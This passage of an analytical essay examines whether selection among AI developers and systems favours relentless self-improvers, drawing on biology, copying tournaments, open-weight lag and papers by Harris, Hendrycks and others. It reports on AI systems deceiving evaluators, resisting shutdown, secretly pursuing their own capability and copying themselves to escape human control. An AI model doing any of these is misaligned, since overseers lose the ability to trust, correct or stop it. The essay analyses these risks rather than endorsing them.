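Copiers do very well while they are rare, because nearly everyone they imitate has fresh information. As they spread, they increasingly copy one another, and their information gets older. The population settles where both types do equally well. If copying is free, that happens when the share of copiers is

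*p* = (*c* − *u*) / (*c*(1 − *u*)),

or about eight ninths in the example. With a 30 per cent chance of disturbance the share falls to 57 per cent, and once *u* reaches *c*, copiers can't spread at all.

The result counts against the strong claim. Innovators never die out, because copiers depend on them, but they can't take over either. Here they end up as one ninth of the population. Copying doesn't raise the population's average gain, which is 0.50, the same as if everyone innovated.

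An agent can do better by combining the two methods. A "critical" learner copies first and studies the environment only if the copied behaviour fails. If everyone in the example did this, the copied behaviour would be wrong only 5 per cent of the time, because half of all disturbances leave the environment as it was. The average gain would be 0.975, provided that checking whether a behaviour worked did not reduce it. A pure copier among them would gain 0.90 and a pure innovator 0.50, so neither could spread.

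*Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2009) tested such strategies in a simulated population of 6,400 individuals on a grid. Critical learning could raise average fitness above that of innovators, although pure copying still won under some conditions. When individuals interacted only with their neighbours, copying could spread even while it made the average individual worse off than if everyone innovated.

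AI developers can test a copied method before relying on it, so critical learning is a realistic option for them. In the example, a critical learner devotes only 2.5 per cent of the benefit to innovation. It does improve itself, as the weak claim requires, but it uses far less than half of its resources to do so.

### A tournament for learning strategies

Rogers's model allows only two behaviours and assumes that innovating carries a fitness penalty. In *Why Copy Others?*, Rendell and colleagues (2010) removed both restrictions. They offered €10,000 for the best learning strategy in a simulated world and received 104 entries.

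The world contained 100 behaviours with different payoffs, which changed from time to time. In each round an agent could innovate to learn the payoff of a behaviour it didn't know, observe what another agent was doing, or perform a behaviour it already knew. Only performing a behaviour produced a payoff. Agents died at random, and those with higher average payoffs were more likely to leave the offspring that replaced them.

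Copying had no built-in advantage, since it took one round, the same as innovating, and was error-prone. In the first stage, agents learned nothing new from 53 per cent of their attempts to copy, mostly because they already knew the behaviour they saw. Yet the winning strategy, *discountmachine*, learned almost entirely by copying, and so did the runner-up. When the researchers altered *discountmachine* so that it could learn only by innovating, it came last among the ten finalists.

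Copying worked because agents usually perform the best behaviour they know, so an agent that watches a rival learns a behaviour the rival has already selected, whereas innovating produces a random one. With the kind of payoffs the tournament used, the best of five random behaviours is worth on average 2.3 times as much as a single one. Similarly, a company that makes AI products releases the method that worked and doesn't disclose the many that failed, so an imitator avoids paying for the failures.

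The tournament also bears on the moderate claim. Strategies that spent more of their rounds on learning of any kind tended to score worse, because they had fewer rounds left to earn payoffs. The most successful strategies learned mainly when their payoffs had just dropped, a sign that the world had changed. However, discoveries in the tournament didn't make later ones easier, so it leaves out the main reason for an AI to keep investing in research.

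Winning strategies did poorly without others to copy. In general, the better a strategy did in the tournament, the less its agents earned when no other strategy was present. Strategies that only copied could do reasonably well alone if their mistakes occasionally produced a new behaviour, but not if they copied perfectly.

Rendell and colleagues say their result challenges the prediction that innovators and copiers will always settle into a stable mixture. In contests between *discountmachine* and its innovating version, the innovators gained a foothold only when each payoff had about a 50 per cent chance of changing every round. Innovators did worse than Rogers's model predicts, but copying errors were also introducing some new behaviours, as innovators would.

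Programmers also copy heavily when they can see each other's work. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* reports that at least half the lines were new in only 3.8 per cent of entries. Half of the entries scored above 0.9 on an index of similarity to the current leader. Unlike the tournament, these contests let people build on what they copied, so improvements could accumulate even though most entries added little. But entrants, unlike companies, could not hide a good solution and keep using it.

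### The Black Queen

Microbes can go further than copying and give up an ability altogether. *The Black Queen Hypothesis* (Morris, Lenski and Zinser, 2012) concerns "leaky" functions, which help the neighbours of the cell that performs them. The name refers to the queen of spades in the card game Hearts, a card every player tries to avoid but someone must hold.

The paper's main example is *Prochlorococcus*, the most abundant photosynthetic bacterium in the ocean. Sunlight produces hydrogen peroxide in seawater, and in sterile water enough builds up within hours to kill *Prochlorococcus*. Its ancestors probably had a gene for an enzyme that destroys the peroxide. *Prochlorococcus* has lost that gene and survives because other microbes still have it. Peroxide passes easily through cell membranes, so a microbe that destroys the peroxide inside its own cell also lowers the level in the water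 around it.

The loss saves each cell about 0.2 per cent of the iron it needs. Morris and colleagues calculate that where iron limits growth, the descendants of a single mutant with this small advantage could make up 99 per cent of the world's *Prochlorococcus* in less than 125 years.

The microbes that keep the gene may survive or die out, depending on what else provides its function. If only the mutant and its ancestor are present, they coexist, because the mutant stops spreading once too few ancestors remain to protect it. But if an unrelated species cleans the water, the mutant can drive its ancestor to extinction. A self-improving AI developer might face the second situation if somebody outside its market, such as a university or a company that makes its money from chips, gave away good methods.

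The hypothesis works only if enough of the benefit leaks. *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* describes experiments with *E. coli* mutants that could not make an amino acid they needed. Their normal neighbours leaked too little of it, so the mutants grew poorly, especially in clusters where they competed for the same small supply. The mutants had an advantage only when the researchers added amino acids or, in the paper's model, when leakage passed a threshold. Similarly, how well AI developers can rely on one another's research depends on how much of it reaches them.

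### How improvements leak between AI developers

A developer can copy a rival in at least three ways. It can read published methods, build on open weights, or train a model on a rival model's answers, which is known as distillation. According to Fast Company Middle East, Google has long complained about distillation, and one actor allegedly sent Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to find out what made it work so well.

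Open weights give a copier everything that training produced, ready to use. Distillation transfers some of a model's abilities but reveals little about how the rival achieved them, so the copier may need to distill again for the next model. A published method is the most useful to a copier that wants to make further improvements of its own, but applying it requires chips and staff.

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones roughly shows how quickly improvements spread. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The four-month figure treats an open model as caught up if it isn't significantly worse than the older closed model. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the average lag to six months.

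In the most recent measurement, from 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The lag is longer for some skills. It is six to seven months for hacking and computer defence (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*) and about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*).

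The true lag is probably somewhat longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them to the public tests. The leading companies also don't always release their best models.

The developers of open models do research too, so a short lag doesn't prove copying. But their much smaller resources suggest that they get some help. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

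In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, from the previous August, with roughly an eleventh of the estimated training compute. If software efficiency doubles every six months, ordinary progress over that interval would only halve the compute needed. Copying could account for part of the remaining reduction, but so could a more efficient design, and the compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

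The lag has lasted for years, which fits Rogers's picture of innovators and copiers better than that of a runaway leader. Some evidence suggests the gap could close. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task a model can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, with open models 4.4 months behind. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla favours open software, and copiers can't keep improving that fast once they have nothing left to copy. The newsletter Interconnects expects "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

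### Family trees of open models

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, has the best public record of who builds on whom. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models there and traced family trees from base models to the versions other people made from them. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, and some other lineages were nearly 40 generations deep.

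"Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem: 2 Million Models on Hugging Face" treats the labels that describe each model, such as its language, task and licence, as a kind of DNA. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But two models with the same parent were on average more similar to each other than to the parent. Random mutation would not produce this pattern, which arose because people had deliberately changed the models in similar directions. Later versions tended to support fewer languages and have shorter documentation.

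These developers specialise, roughly as *Prochlorococcus* did, and leave the expensive initial training to someone else. Their models can be very numerous even if none of the developers could train a new base model. Developers can also merge models, so a few models had two or more parents, but Laufer and colleagues found this much rarer than descent from one.

The study also suggests that licences are a weak defence against copying. The licence changed in about 15 per cent of 320,065 parent–child pairs, usually to a more permissive one, even where this may have broken the original terms. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the agreement, but models derived from Gemma-licensed ones were most often released under licences with no such condition.

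The labels don't indicate how capable the models are, and Laufer and colleagues counted only the relationships that developers chose to record. The trees are good evidence that developers often build on other people's models, but they don't show whether the copiers do well.

### What protects an innovator

A company can defend against copying by keeping its weights and methods private and limiting what customers see of a model's reasoning. But it faces the same problem as agents in the tournament, which could earn only by using their best behaviours where others might see them. If a company never releases a model, it can still use the model for research without giving rivals any answers to train on, but the model brings in no money from customers. Staff can also take what they know to a competitor.

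A lead can also become more valuable as progress speeds up. If software efficiency doubles every six months, a developer four months ahead is about 1.6 times as efficient as its imitators. If AI research speeds up until efficiency doubles every two months, the same four-month lead makes the developer four times as efficient. Imitators would then have to copy faster to stay as close as they are now. They might manage this, since they could use AI for copying too, and a copied model that is good at research would speed up their own work. The self-improver is safest if it keeps its best research tools secret.

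The last defence is that copying takes skill. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1990 that a company's own research helps it recognise and use discoveries made elsewhere, an ability they called absorptive capacity. A developer with no researchers may not know why a published method works or which of a hundred to try. A copier also needs chips to run the experiments that adapt the method to its own system. This is a good argument for the weak claim, because even a committed copier has to do some research, though not necessarily as much as the leader.

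### When copying pays better

A simple comparison brings these considerations together. Suppose an improvement earns its inventor extra income until rivals have it too, after which competition removes the extra profit. Inventing it pays better than waiting to copy it if

monthly extra income × months of lead > cost of research − cost of copying.

If the research costs $1 billion, copying costs $100 million and the extra income is $300 million a month, the inventor needs a lead of more than three months to come out ahead of the copier. A four-month lead leaves it $300 million better off, and a two-month lead leaves it $300 million worse off. The current lag of open models is close to this threshold, but the threshold depends entirely on made-up figures.

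Copying is therefore the better choice where methods leak quickly, are easy to test and remain useful for a long time. It is worse where conditions change before the copy is ready, or where customers strongly prefer the best product, so that even a short lead brings in a lot of money. Short leads have so far benefited innovators in the AI market, since closed models handled most of the text in Nagle and Yue's data even though open models were only a few months behind.

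If an improvement also speeds up the search for the next one, its value to the inventor includes part of the next one's value. A developer might therefore rationally invest in research that loses money on every product, as long as its lead keeps growing.

The choice also depends on what everyone else does. A developer loses little by stopping innovation while many others continue, but once the last innovator stops, there is nobody left to copy. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* describes economic models in which each agent leaves exploration to the others, so the group explores less than it should for its own benefit. Experiments with people have given mixed results. If AI developers behaved as these models predict, competition would hold research spending down, contrary to the moderate claim.

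A relentless self-improver can still copy, and because it wants only capability, it has every reason to copy a rival's methods when that takes fewer resources than inventing its own. But a paperclip maximizer can copy the same methods just as easily, including any that the self-improver invented.

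## Designed successors and human selection

Developers choose which of their rivals' methods to copy and which changes to make to their own systems, whereas bacteria don't choose their mutations. Most of the evidence from biology therefore concerns blind change and may not carry over to AI systems that people or other AI systems design for a purpose. Wild finches also breed without anyone selecting them, while people decide which AI systems get chips.

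### Programs that design other programs

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, modelled a population of programs that design their own successors. A program may propose any of several successors, each with some probability, so the possible lines of descent form a branching tree. No line returns to an earlier design, whereas in biology a later mutation can reverse an earlier one.

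People own the computers, so they decide which of a program's proposed successors to run, though they can't decide what it proposes. In the model, a program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people give to its successors. They might choose that amount based on the program's results at some task or on their own opinion of the program.

### Why designed successors can get worse

The geneticist Ronald Fisher proved in 1930 that without mutation, a population's mean fitness can never fall. It rises each generation by the variance in fitness (the average squared distance from the mean) divided by the mean. If half of a population has a fitness of 1.5 and half has 1, the mean is 1.25 and the variance is 0.0625, so the mean rises by 0.05. The fitter type makes up 60 per cent of the next generation.

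Mutation can cancel this gain. Suppose a type has a fitness of 1.5, but 40 per cent of its offspring carry fatal mutations. Its effective fitness is only 0.9. A type with a fitness of 1.1 that loses 5 per cent of its offspring to fatal mutations has an effective fitness of about 1.05 and displaces it. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, because the winner occupies a low, broad hill of fitness instead of a high, narrow peak. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect.

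A designed successor can differ from its parent far more than a mutant does, so Fisher's result gives even less assurance about AI. Harris's simplest counterexample is a tree without branches, in which each program designs a single, slightly worse successor. People have nothing else to fund, so fitness keeps falling. A capable program can design a worse successor because it can be good at its task but bad at designing programs. A temporary drop in fitness may also be necessary to reach a much better design.

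### The lineage exponent

In the long run, a program's success depends on how well all its descendants do. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent, the long-run growth factor per generation of everything descended from one program. Over *n* generations, the growth factor is the *n*th root of the product of the descendants' average fitness in each generation, and the exponent is the value this approaches as *n* grows. A lineage with a higher exponent than all the others combined eventually takes over the population.

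Suppose lineages A and B start at equal size. A has a constant fitness of 1.5. B has a fitness of 1 in the first generation, then 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, and 2 from then on.

| Generations completed | Size of A | Size of B | B's share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 33% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 39% |
| 6 | 11.4 | 9.7 | 46% |
| 7 | 17.1 | 19.4 | 53% |
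| 10 | 57.7 | 154.8 | 73% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 158,545 | 98% |

B overtakes A at generation 7, and it takes over in the end because its exponent is 2 and A's is 1.5. B's five weak generations at the start don't affect its exponent, which is an average over thousands of generations.

Suppose B stops improving when its growth rate reaches 1.5, the same as A's. By then B has fallen to about a third of the population, and it stays at that share. If B instead stops at 1.6, it overtakes A at generation 14. If it stops at 1.49, it eventually disappears, although its size relative to A takes about 100 generations to halve. The outcome therefore depends mainly on the growth rate at which B stops improving.

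Comparing exponents doesn't always show which lineage will win. Harris compares a lineage with a constant fitness of 1 to one whose fitness is 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on. Both have an exponent of 1, but the second lineage's fitness is always lower, and after 99 generations it is a hundredth of the size of the first. Some lineages have no exponent because their good and bad periods keep getting longer, so the average never settles. Such a lineage might repeatedly come close to taking over without ever winning for good.

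In another of the paper's examples, early steps matter most. The first program has a fitness of 1, and every program has two equally likely successors, one better and one worse. Each successor's fitness differs from its parent's by 0.5 at the first step, and this difference halves at each later step. The line that improves every time approaches a fitness of 2. A line that starts with the worse successor never rises above 1. Even a line whose only bad step is the tenth has a limit of about 1.998, so its share of the population still falls to zero in the end.

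Someone has to keep funding B while it is behind. If people ran only the best program in each generation, they would drop B after the first. The eventual winners among Lenski's bacteria survived a similar period because the flask was large and their rivals had not yet eliminated them. People can also fund B because they expect it to improve, as investors did when they funded research by AI developers that spent more than they earned. Such foresight can save a slow starter that blind selection would probably eliminate, but it can also waste resources on a lineage that people wrongly expect to reach 2.

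### What the locking condition adds

Harris shows that fitness does rise under an extra condition called locking. Every program must have at least some fixed probability of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only produces copies of itself. If there is also an upper limit on fitness, the average fitness of the population approaches the highest value any program can reach.

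Locking works by preserving each advance. Suppose a program with a fitness of 2 is a bad designer, and 90 per cent of its successors have a fitness of 1 while the other 10 per cent are locked copies of itself. At first there is one locked copy for every nine bad successors, but the locked copies double every generation while the others only replace themselves, so the locked copies are the majority after four generations. A developer that keeps the weights of its old models has a similar safeguard, because it can return to an old model if the new one performs poorly.

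The guarantee is much weaker if every program has only a 10 per cent chance of a successor at least as good as itself. If the best reachable fitness is 2, the population's long-run growth factor is then at least 0.2, and average fitness may keep rising and falling forever.

The proof for locking implies that the share of locked programs approaches 100 per cent, which counts against the strong claim. As fitness nears its limit, programs that still redesign themselves have almost nothing left to gain, and some of their successors become locked in each generation. Self-improvement therefore produces the winning programs and then almost disappears. This result is partly built into the model, because locked programs never change back.

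The result is different if fitness has no upper limit. New programs can then keep overtaking all the old locked ones, so lineages that continue to redesign themselves remain important. Average fitness eventually reaches any level, but a large part of the population may be useless at any time because many new designs fail. Real AI systems probably do face some limit because energy and materials are finite, though it could be very far above anything that exists now.

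### When people reward appearances

A program whose fitness depends on human judgment can gain resources by seeming better than it is. Harris models fitness as the sum of two contributions, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate the program. If the two evolve independently, locking holds, and fitness has a limit, then selection pushes both to their maximum. For example, if capability can contribute up to 1.5 and deception up to 0.5, only a program with the most of both reaches a total of 2.

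The paper suggests that people should allocate computing power to programs based on objective tests instead of their own impressions. Programs might still exploit flaws in a test, but selection would no longer favour skill at fooling human evaluators.

The result depends on the assumption that deception and capability don't compete for resources. If a program had to divide a fixed amount of computing power between doing its task and impressing its evaluator, it might do best to spend all of it on whichever was rewarded more. The general lesson that selection favours whatever people reward, even unknowingly, is probably more robust.

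### What the model omits

The programs in the model don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to people's behaviour. They also can't merge or reuse parts of one another's code, so the model leaves out copying from rivals, which can take away much of an innovator's advantage.

The model also has no frequency dependence, meaning that a program's fitness depends only on the program itself and not on how common it or its rivals are. Two lineages can therefore coexist for good only if they are almost exactly equally fit. The model can't represent the coexistence of the L and S bacteria, which was possible because one fed on the other's waste. Its tendency to produce a single winner is partly a result of this simplification and should not count as evidence for the strong claim.

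Harris also assumes that people keep control of the computers, and doesn't model how competition between them might affect their choices.

### Whether competition or people decide

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that people will have much less choice than they seem to. Companies and armies that use the most effective AI agents will beat those that don't, so competition will decide which agents spread even if people formally approve each one. Hendrycks expects the most successful agents to be selfish, meaning that their behavior spreads their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. For example, an agent told to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and an agent that is hard to switch off tends to outlast one that is easy to switch off.

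This differs from the claim that self-improvers win. An old payroll program that nobody dares to replace is selfish in this sense, although it never improves, and a self-improver could share its resources and let people switch it off.

Hendrycks expects the systems with the fewest constraints from their original programmers to improve themselves the fastest. But he also says that a paperclip maximizer would not be very fit among rivals that lack its obsession, because pursuing one objective to the extreme involves trade-offs. The same objection applies to an agent obsessed with its own capability, unless extra capability keeps bringing in more resources than it uses.

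The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich respond in *The Selfish Machine* by comparing AI systems with domestic animals. The usual test of domestication is whether people control an animal's reproduction. By this test, cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Today's AI systems are fully domesticated, because developers decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. Dog breeders often kept aggressive animals from breeding, and many breeds became gentle as a result. Boudry and Friederich add that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select the most lethal AI.

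Hendrycks anticipates this answer, arguing that people who must stay competitive select whatever helps them compete, so their choices may differ little from natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply with examples of competitive industries that became safer. Airlines compete hard, but customers and regulators care about crashes, and a security failure can ruin a company. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

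The airline example is good evidence that competition can reward safety, but it applies best to failures that people can see. A plane crash is obvious, but a customer may never discover that an AI system exaggerated the quality of its work. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems are harder to understand than aircraft and have far more uses, which makes them harder to regulate.

They also argue that an AI that redesigns itself would not be subject to blind selection, because it would plan its changes. That is true of each change, but planning doesn't end competition between lineages. In Harris's model, every successor is designed, and most lineages still die out. An AI without rivals might be able to stop selection altogether, but one AI among many could only try to plan for it.

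### The dispute over feral AI

The terms "breeder" and "ecosystem" come from a paper on "evolvable AI" that the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. According to The Living Library, they examine when AI systems become able to evolve, what behaviour would then emerge and how people could govern it. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they expect such evolution to be fast because an AI can pass on improvements it has acquired and can improve by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation. They want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under complete, centralised human control. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, they accept that this would make a catastrophe less likely, but think an AI could still escape that control.

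Boudry agrees that feral AI would be dangerous. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, a May 2026 essay in Quillette, he notes that natural selection is very good at producing pests that resist removal. After centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox. But in a letter to the journal, Boudry argued that the three researchers had overstated how close the danger is.

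Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeder selection can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* that this was equally true of animal breeding until recently. Breeders improved dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes.

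The comparison with dogs is less useful when one AI design runs in millions of places. A dangerous dog harms the people near it, and its breeder can usually find out before it has many descendants. But suppose an AI fails dangerously once in a million uses. A test of 100,000 uses would miss the problem about nine times in ten, and at 100 million uses a day, the failure would happen about 100 times daily.

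They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think it could give AI systems leverage over people and help them gain further abilities, including the ability to reproduce with heritable variation. Boudry thinks current language models only appear to deceive, because fooling people doesn't affect a deployed model's future spread. This is probably right about a single conversation but less convincing for a series of models, since a model that impresses users gets more use, and its developer has a reason to build the next one the same way.

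Müller and colleagues point out that current AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation, although they say that evolution did not produce this ability. Ecosystem selection requires self-copying, but the copies must also survive, differ from one another and pass on their differences. Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-copying agents but rejects their appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that avoiding a technology can also do harm.

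In a second letter to the journal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say that regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it. One natural threshold is the point at which unauthorised copies appear faster than people can remove them. Suppose each copy makes one more every week. If people then find and delete 60 per cent of all copies, the number falls by a fifth each week and the type dies out. If they delete only 40 per cent, the number grows by a fifth each week.

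Even above this threshold, selection might not favour relentless self-improvers. A feral program would need to copy itself quickly, avoid detection and run on whatever computers it could get into. Small programs could have an advantage, much as Spiegelman's RNA multiplied faster after losing most of its length. Large models need expensive chips, whose owners would probably notice if someone else were using them. Larger models would be better at breaking into well-defended computers, though, and improving defences might force feral programs to keep improving too. Boudry notes that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and that arms races in nature rarely end in permanent victory for one side. Ecosystem selection could therefore make the weak claim true without leaving relentless self-improvers as the only survivors.

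### What buyers and developers reward

Buyers generally want AI systems that are useful, cheap and reliable. If a system does a company's accounts well, the company uses it more, and the developer runs more copies. The buyer doesn't care whether the system improved itself or its developer improved it.

Self-improvement during use could make a product harder to sell. Suppose two systems check invoices equally well, but one uses a fifth of its computing power to improve itself. If computing power is the only expense, that system has to charge $1.25 for work its rival does for $1. If self-improvement lowers its price by 5 per cent a month, it will be cheaper after five months, at 97 cents. But buyers have no reason to pay extra until then, since they can switch later. Like lineage B, the self-improving system needs someone else to fund it while it is more expensive.

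Buyers who need reliability have another reason to avoid a product that keeps changing itself. A hospital that has tested one version of a diagnostic system would have to test it again after every significant change. It would probably prefer a system that stays the same until the developer releases a new version. This preference gives developers a reason to improve their products, but not to build products that improve themselves.

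Unlike most buyers, developers want AI systems that are good at AI research. A system that helps build a better successor brings in customers and investors, so the developer has good reason to give it many chips. Breeder selection can therefore strongly favour the ability to improve AI. But a developer also wants to choose what its research systems work on. If a system used chips meant for the next product to make itself more capable in a way nobody had asked for, the developer would have reason to retrain or replace it.

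The developer could do so only if it noticed. Hendrycks lists usefulness among the traits likely to spread, along with merely appearing useful and skill at gaining influence over the people who decide whether to keep a system. A research system that secretly worked on its own capability might survive if its official work was good enough. But the secret work would use computing power, so an equally capable system that didn't do it would usually get more official work done. Selection would favour the secret work only if the extra capability more than made up for this loss.

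### Models, firms and people with AI

Selection can affect self-improvement differently depending on what it acts on. When selection acts on models, a model's tendency to seek self-improvement persists only if developers keep it in each new model.

If selection acts on firms, the research budget becomes more important. A firm can keep improving for decades even if none of its models tries to improve itself and each lasts only a few months. The firm passes on its staff, methods, computers and spending habits from year to year.

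Selection among firms can even reverse the effect of choices inside them, so that the overall share of effort spent on research rises although each firm reduces its own. Suppose two firms start with 100 chips each, and both shift some effort from research to customers over the next year. The firm that does more research doubles in size, while the other grows by 10 per cent.

| | Chips at the start | Share used for research | Chips a year later | Share used for research |
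|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm X | 100 | 80% | 200 | 75% |
| Firm Y | 100 | 20% | 110 | 15% |
| Both together | 200 | 50% | 310 | 54% |

Both firms reduce their research share, but the industry's share rises at first because firm X, the research-heavy one, grows faster. Once X has nearly all the chips, the industry's research share must fall with X's. A rising industry research share is therefore good evidence that selection among firms currently favours research, but much weaker evidence about where the process will end.

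People and AI systems might also come to reproduce as a unit. The biologist Paul Rainey, who worked on the *Pseudomonas* experiments, studies transitions in which separate things become parts of a new individual. For example, the complex cells of plants and animals began as a merger of simpler microbes. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, an earlier paper by Rainey, distinguishes such transitions from changes in how information is stored and passed on. A transition in individuality requires a new unit on which selection can act, so heavy use of AI is not enough.

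*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes three ways AI could change human evolution. A central AI system might persist for generations and influence how people live without reproducing. AI systems might instead reproduce and form partnerships with people, as separate species do. Or parents might pass an AI on to their children as a normal part of their upbringing. Only the last two could produce a combined lineage of people and AI, because the central system has no offspring.

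If selection acted on such pairs, an AI would do well when it helped its human partner leave descendants who kept the AI. An AI that took most of the household's money to improve itself would probably do badly. Selection would then favour only as much self-improvement as benefited the pair.

Selection among human families could shape AI models only if the models were closely tied to those families. If a new model appears every six months and a human generation lasts 25 years, there are 50 generations of models for each generation of people. Models that also spread through sales or downloads could evolve to suit buyers long before selection among families had any effect. Rainey points to cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that have become infectious and now evolve as separate lineages, harming the animals they infect. These cancers began as part of an animal's body, but once they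 could spread to other animals, their survival no longer depended on that animal's offspring.

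## Whether a winner must want self-improvement

Selection acts on what agents do, so a desire can spread through competition only if it makes agents behave differently from rivals that lack it. If Omohundro is right that almost any capable agent would improve itself, the strong claim holds only if agents that want improvement for its own sake compete better than the rest.

### Copying the behaviour without the goal

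An agent may be able to copy the competitive behaviour of an agent with a different goal, which is known as strategy stealing. The name comes from a proof about certain board games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano applied the idea to AI. Suppose an AI with goals that nobody wanted controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the rest. Now divide the people into 99 groups, each with 1 per cent of the resources and as good at competing as the AI. None of the 100 competitors has an edge over the others, so all should gain about the same influence, and people would keep 99 per cent. The argument, which Christiano credits to Jessica Taylor, assumes that for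 any strategy the AI could use to gain long-run influence, an equally wealthy group of people has a similar strategy that gains about as much, and that the group can decide later how to use it.

The argument applies equally to a contest between a relentless self-improver and a paperclip maximizer. If the self-improver wins customers by redesigning its algorithms and buying more chips, the paperclip maximizer can do the same, as long as it puts off making paperclips until the competition eases.

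Carl Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, had already described such a contest between two civilisations that settle space. The Locusts care only about spreading as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians want to fill the stars with happy lives, but they put off creating those lives until they have nowhere left to reach. They spread slightly more slowly than the Locusts only because each probe must carry instructions for what to do afterwards. Shulman guesses that this might slow a probe by only one part in a trillion, because it already has to carry fuel, machinery and a vast store of technical knowledge. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind when the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years.

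The economist Robin Hanson agreed in a comment that a patient civilisation could keep a large share of the territory, but warned that this takes "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

Christiano thinks the strategy-stealing assumption is false in detail but close enough to the truth to act on, and lists eleven ways it could fail. Several of them depend on what an agent wants. If an AI with 1 per cent of resources spends all of them on long-run influence while people spend only a tenth of theirs, it could end up with about 10 per cent of the influence. An agent that needs to keep fragile humans alive is open to threats that wouldn't work on a paperclip maximizer. An agent with scruples about how it gains resources may fall behind one without any.

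Competition could therefore eliminate many final goals, especially those that require using many resources now. A chess robot that must play a game every hour is at a disadvantage against one that wants to have played as many games as possible by the end of time, because the second robot can postpone its games. But a vast number of goals can be postponed, and most of them have nothing to do with self-improvement.

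### When research stops paying

Suppose a relentless self-improver and a patient paperclip maximizer start with equal resources, and both spend 60 per cent of their income on research while returns are high. They grow at the same rate, so selection favours neither, however long this period lasts.

Then the returns to research run out, and the paperclip maximizer moves its whole income into growth and expands by 10 per cent a month. The self-improver still spends 60 per cent of its income on research that no longer helps, and expands by 4 per cent. After a year it has about a third of their combined resources, after five years about 3 per cent, and after ten years less than one part in 800. The self-improver would start to lose ground even before the returns reached zero, as soon as its research took away more growth than it added.

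A far-sighted self-improver would foresee that its research could make it lose. It could cut that research for as long as it has rivals, and plan to resume once it is safe. It would then keep up with the paperclip maximizer, but only by behaving in exactly the same way, so its goal would make no difference to how well it competes.

Supporters of the strong claim have a good answer. If competition never lets up, the paperclip maximizer never makes a paperclip, so its goal doesn't affect its behavior and selection does nothing to preserve it. Spiegelman's RNA lost the instructions it no longer used. A desire for paperclips could similarly be lost over thousands of redesigns, while a desire for capability would be in use every day.

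Shulman expects computers to resist such decay far better than organisms, because they can compare redundant copies and correct errors. If each of three copies of a file has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about three in a trillion. This protects the text of a goal very well, but a mind that has redesigned itself many times may still come to interpret the text differently.

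### What it costs to keep a goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* uses this problem of interpretation as its main reply to strategy stealing. A paperclip is a piece of bent wire that matters at a human scale, so an agent whose understanding of physics keeps improving must repeatedly work out what counts as a paperclip in its new picture of the world. It must also keep wanting paperclips after learning that the desire was an accident of training, and refuse any change that would make it more competitive but weaken the desire. All of this takes computing power. A rival that wants intelligence and power for their own sake avoids much of the work, so according to the essay, it should pull ahead.

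The essay gives no estimate of how much computing power this takes, and the argument depends on the amount. Suppose that keeping its goal reduces an agent's growth rate by a share *c*. When its rival has doubled *n* times, the goal-keeper's size relative to the rival is

2^(−*cn*).

About 130 doublings would turn one tonne of machines into the mass of the Milky Way, so growth within our galaxy can't involve many more than that.

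| Share of growth lost by keeping the goal | Goal-keeper's size relative to its rival after 130 doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 41% |
| 5% | 1.1% |
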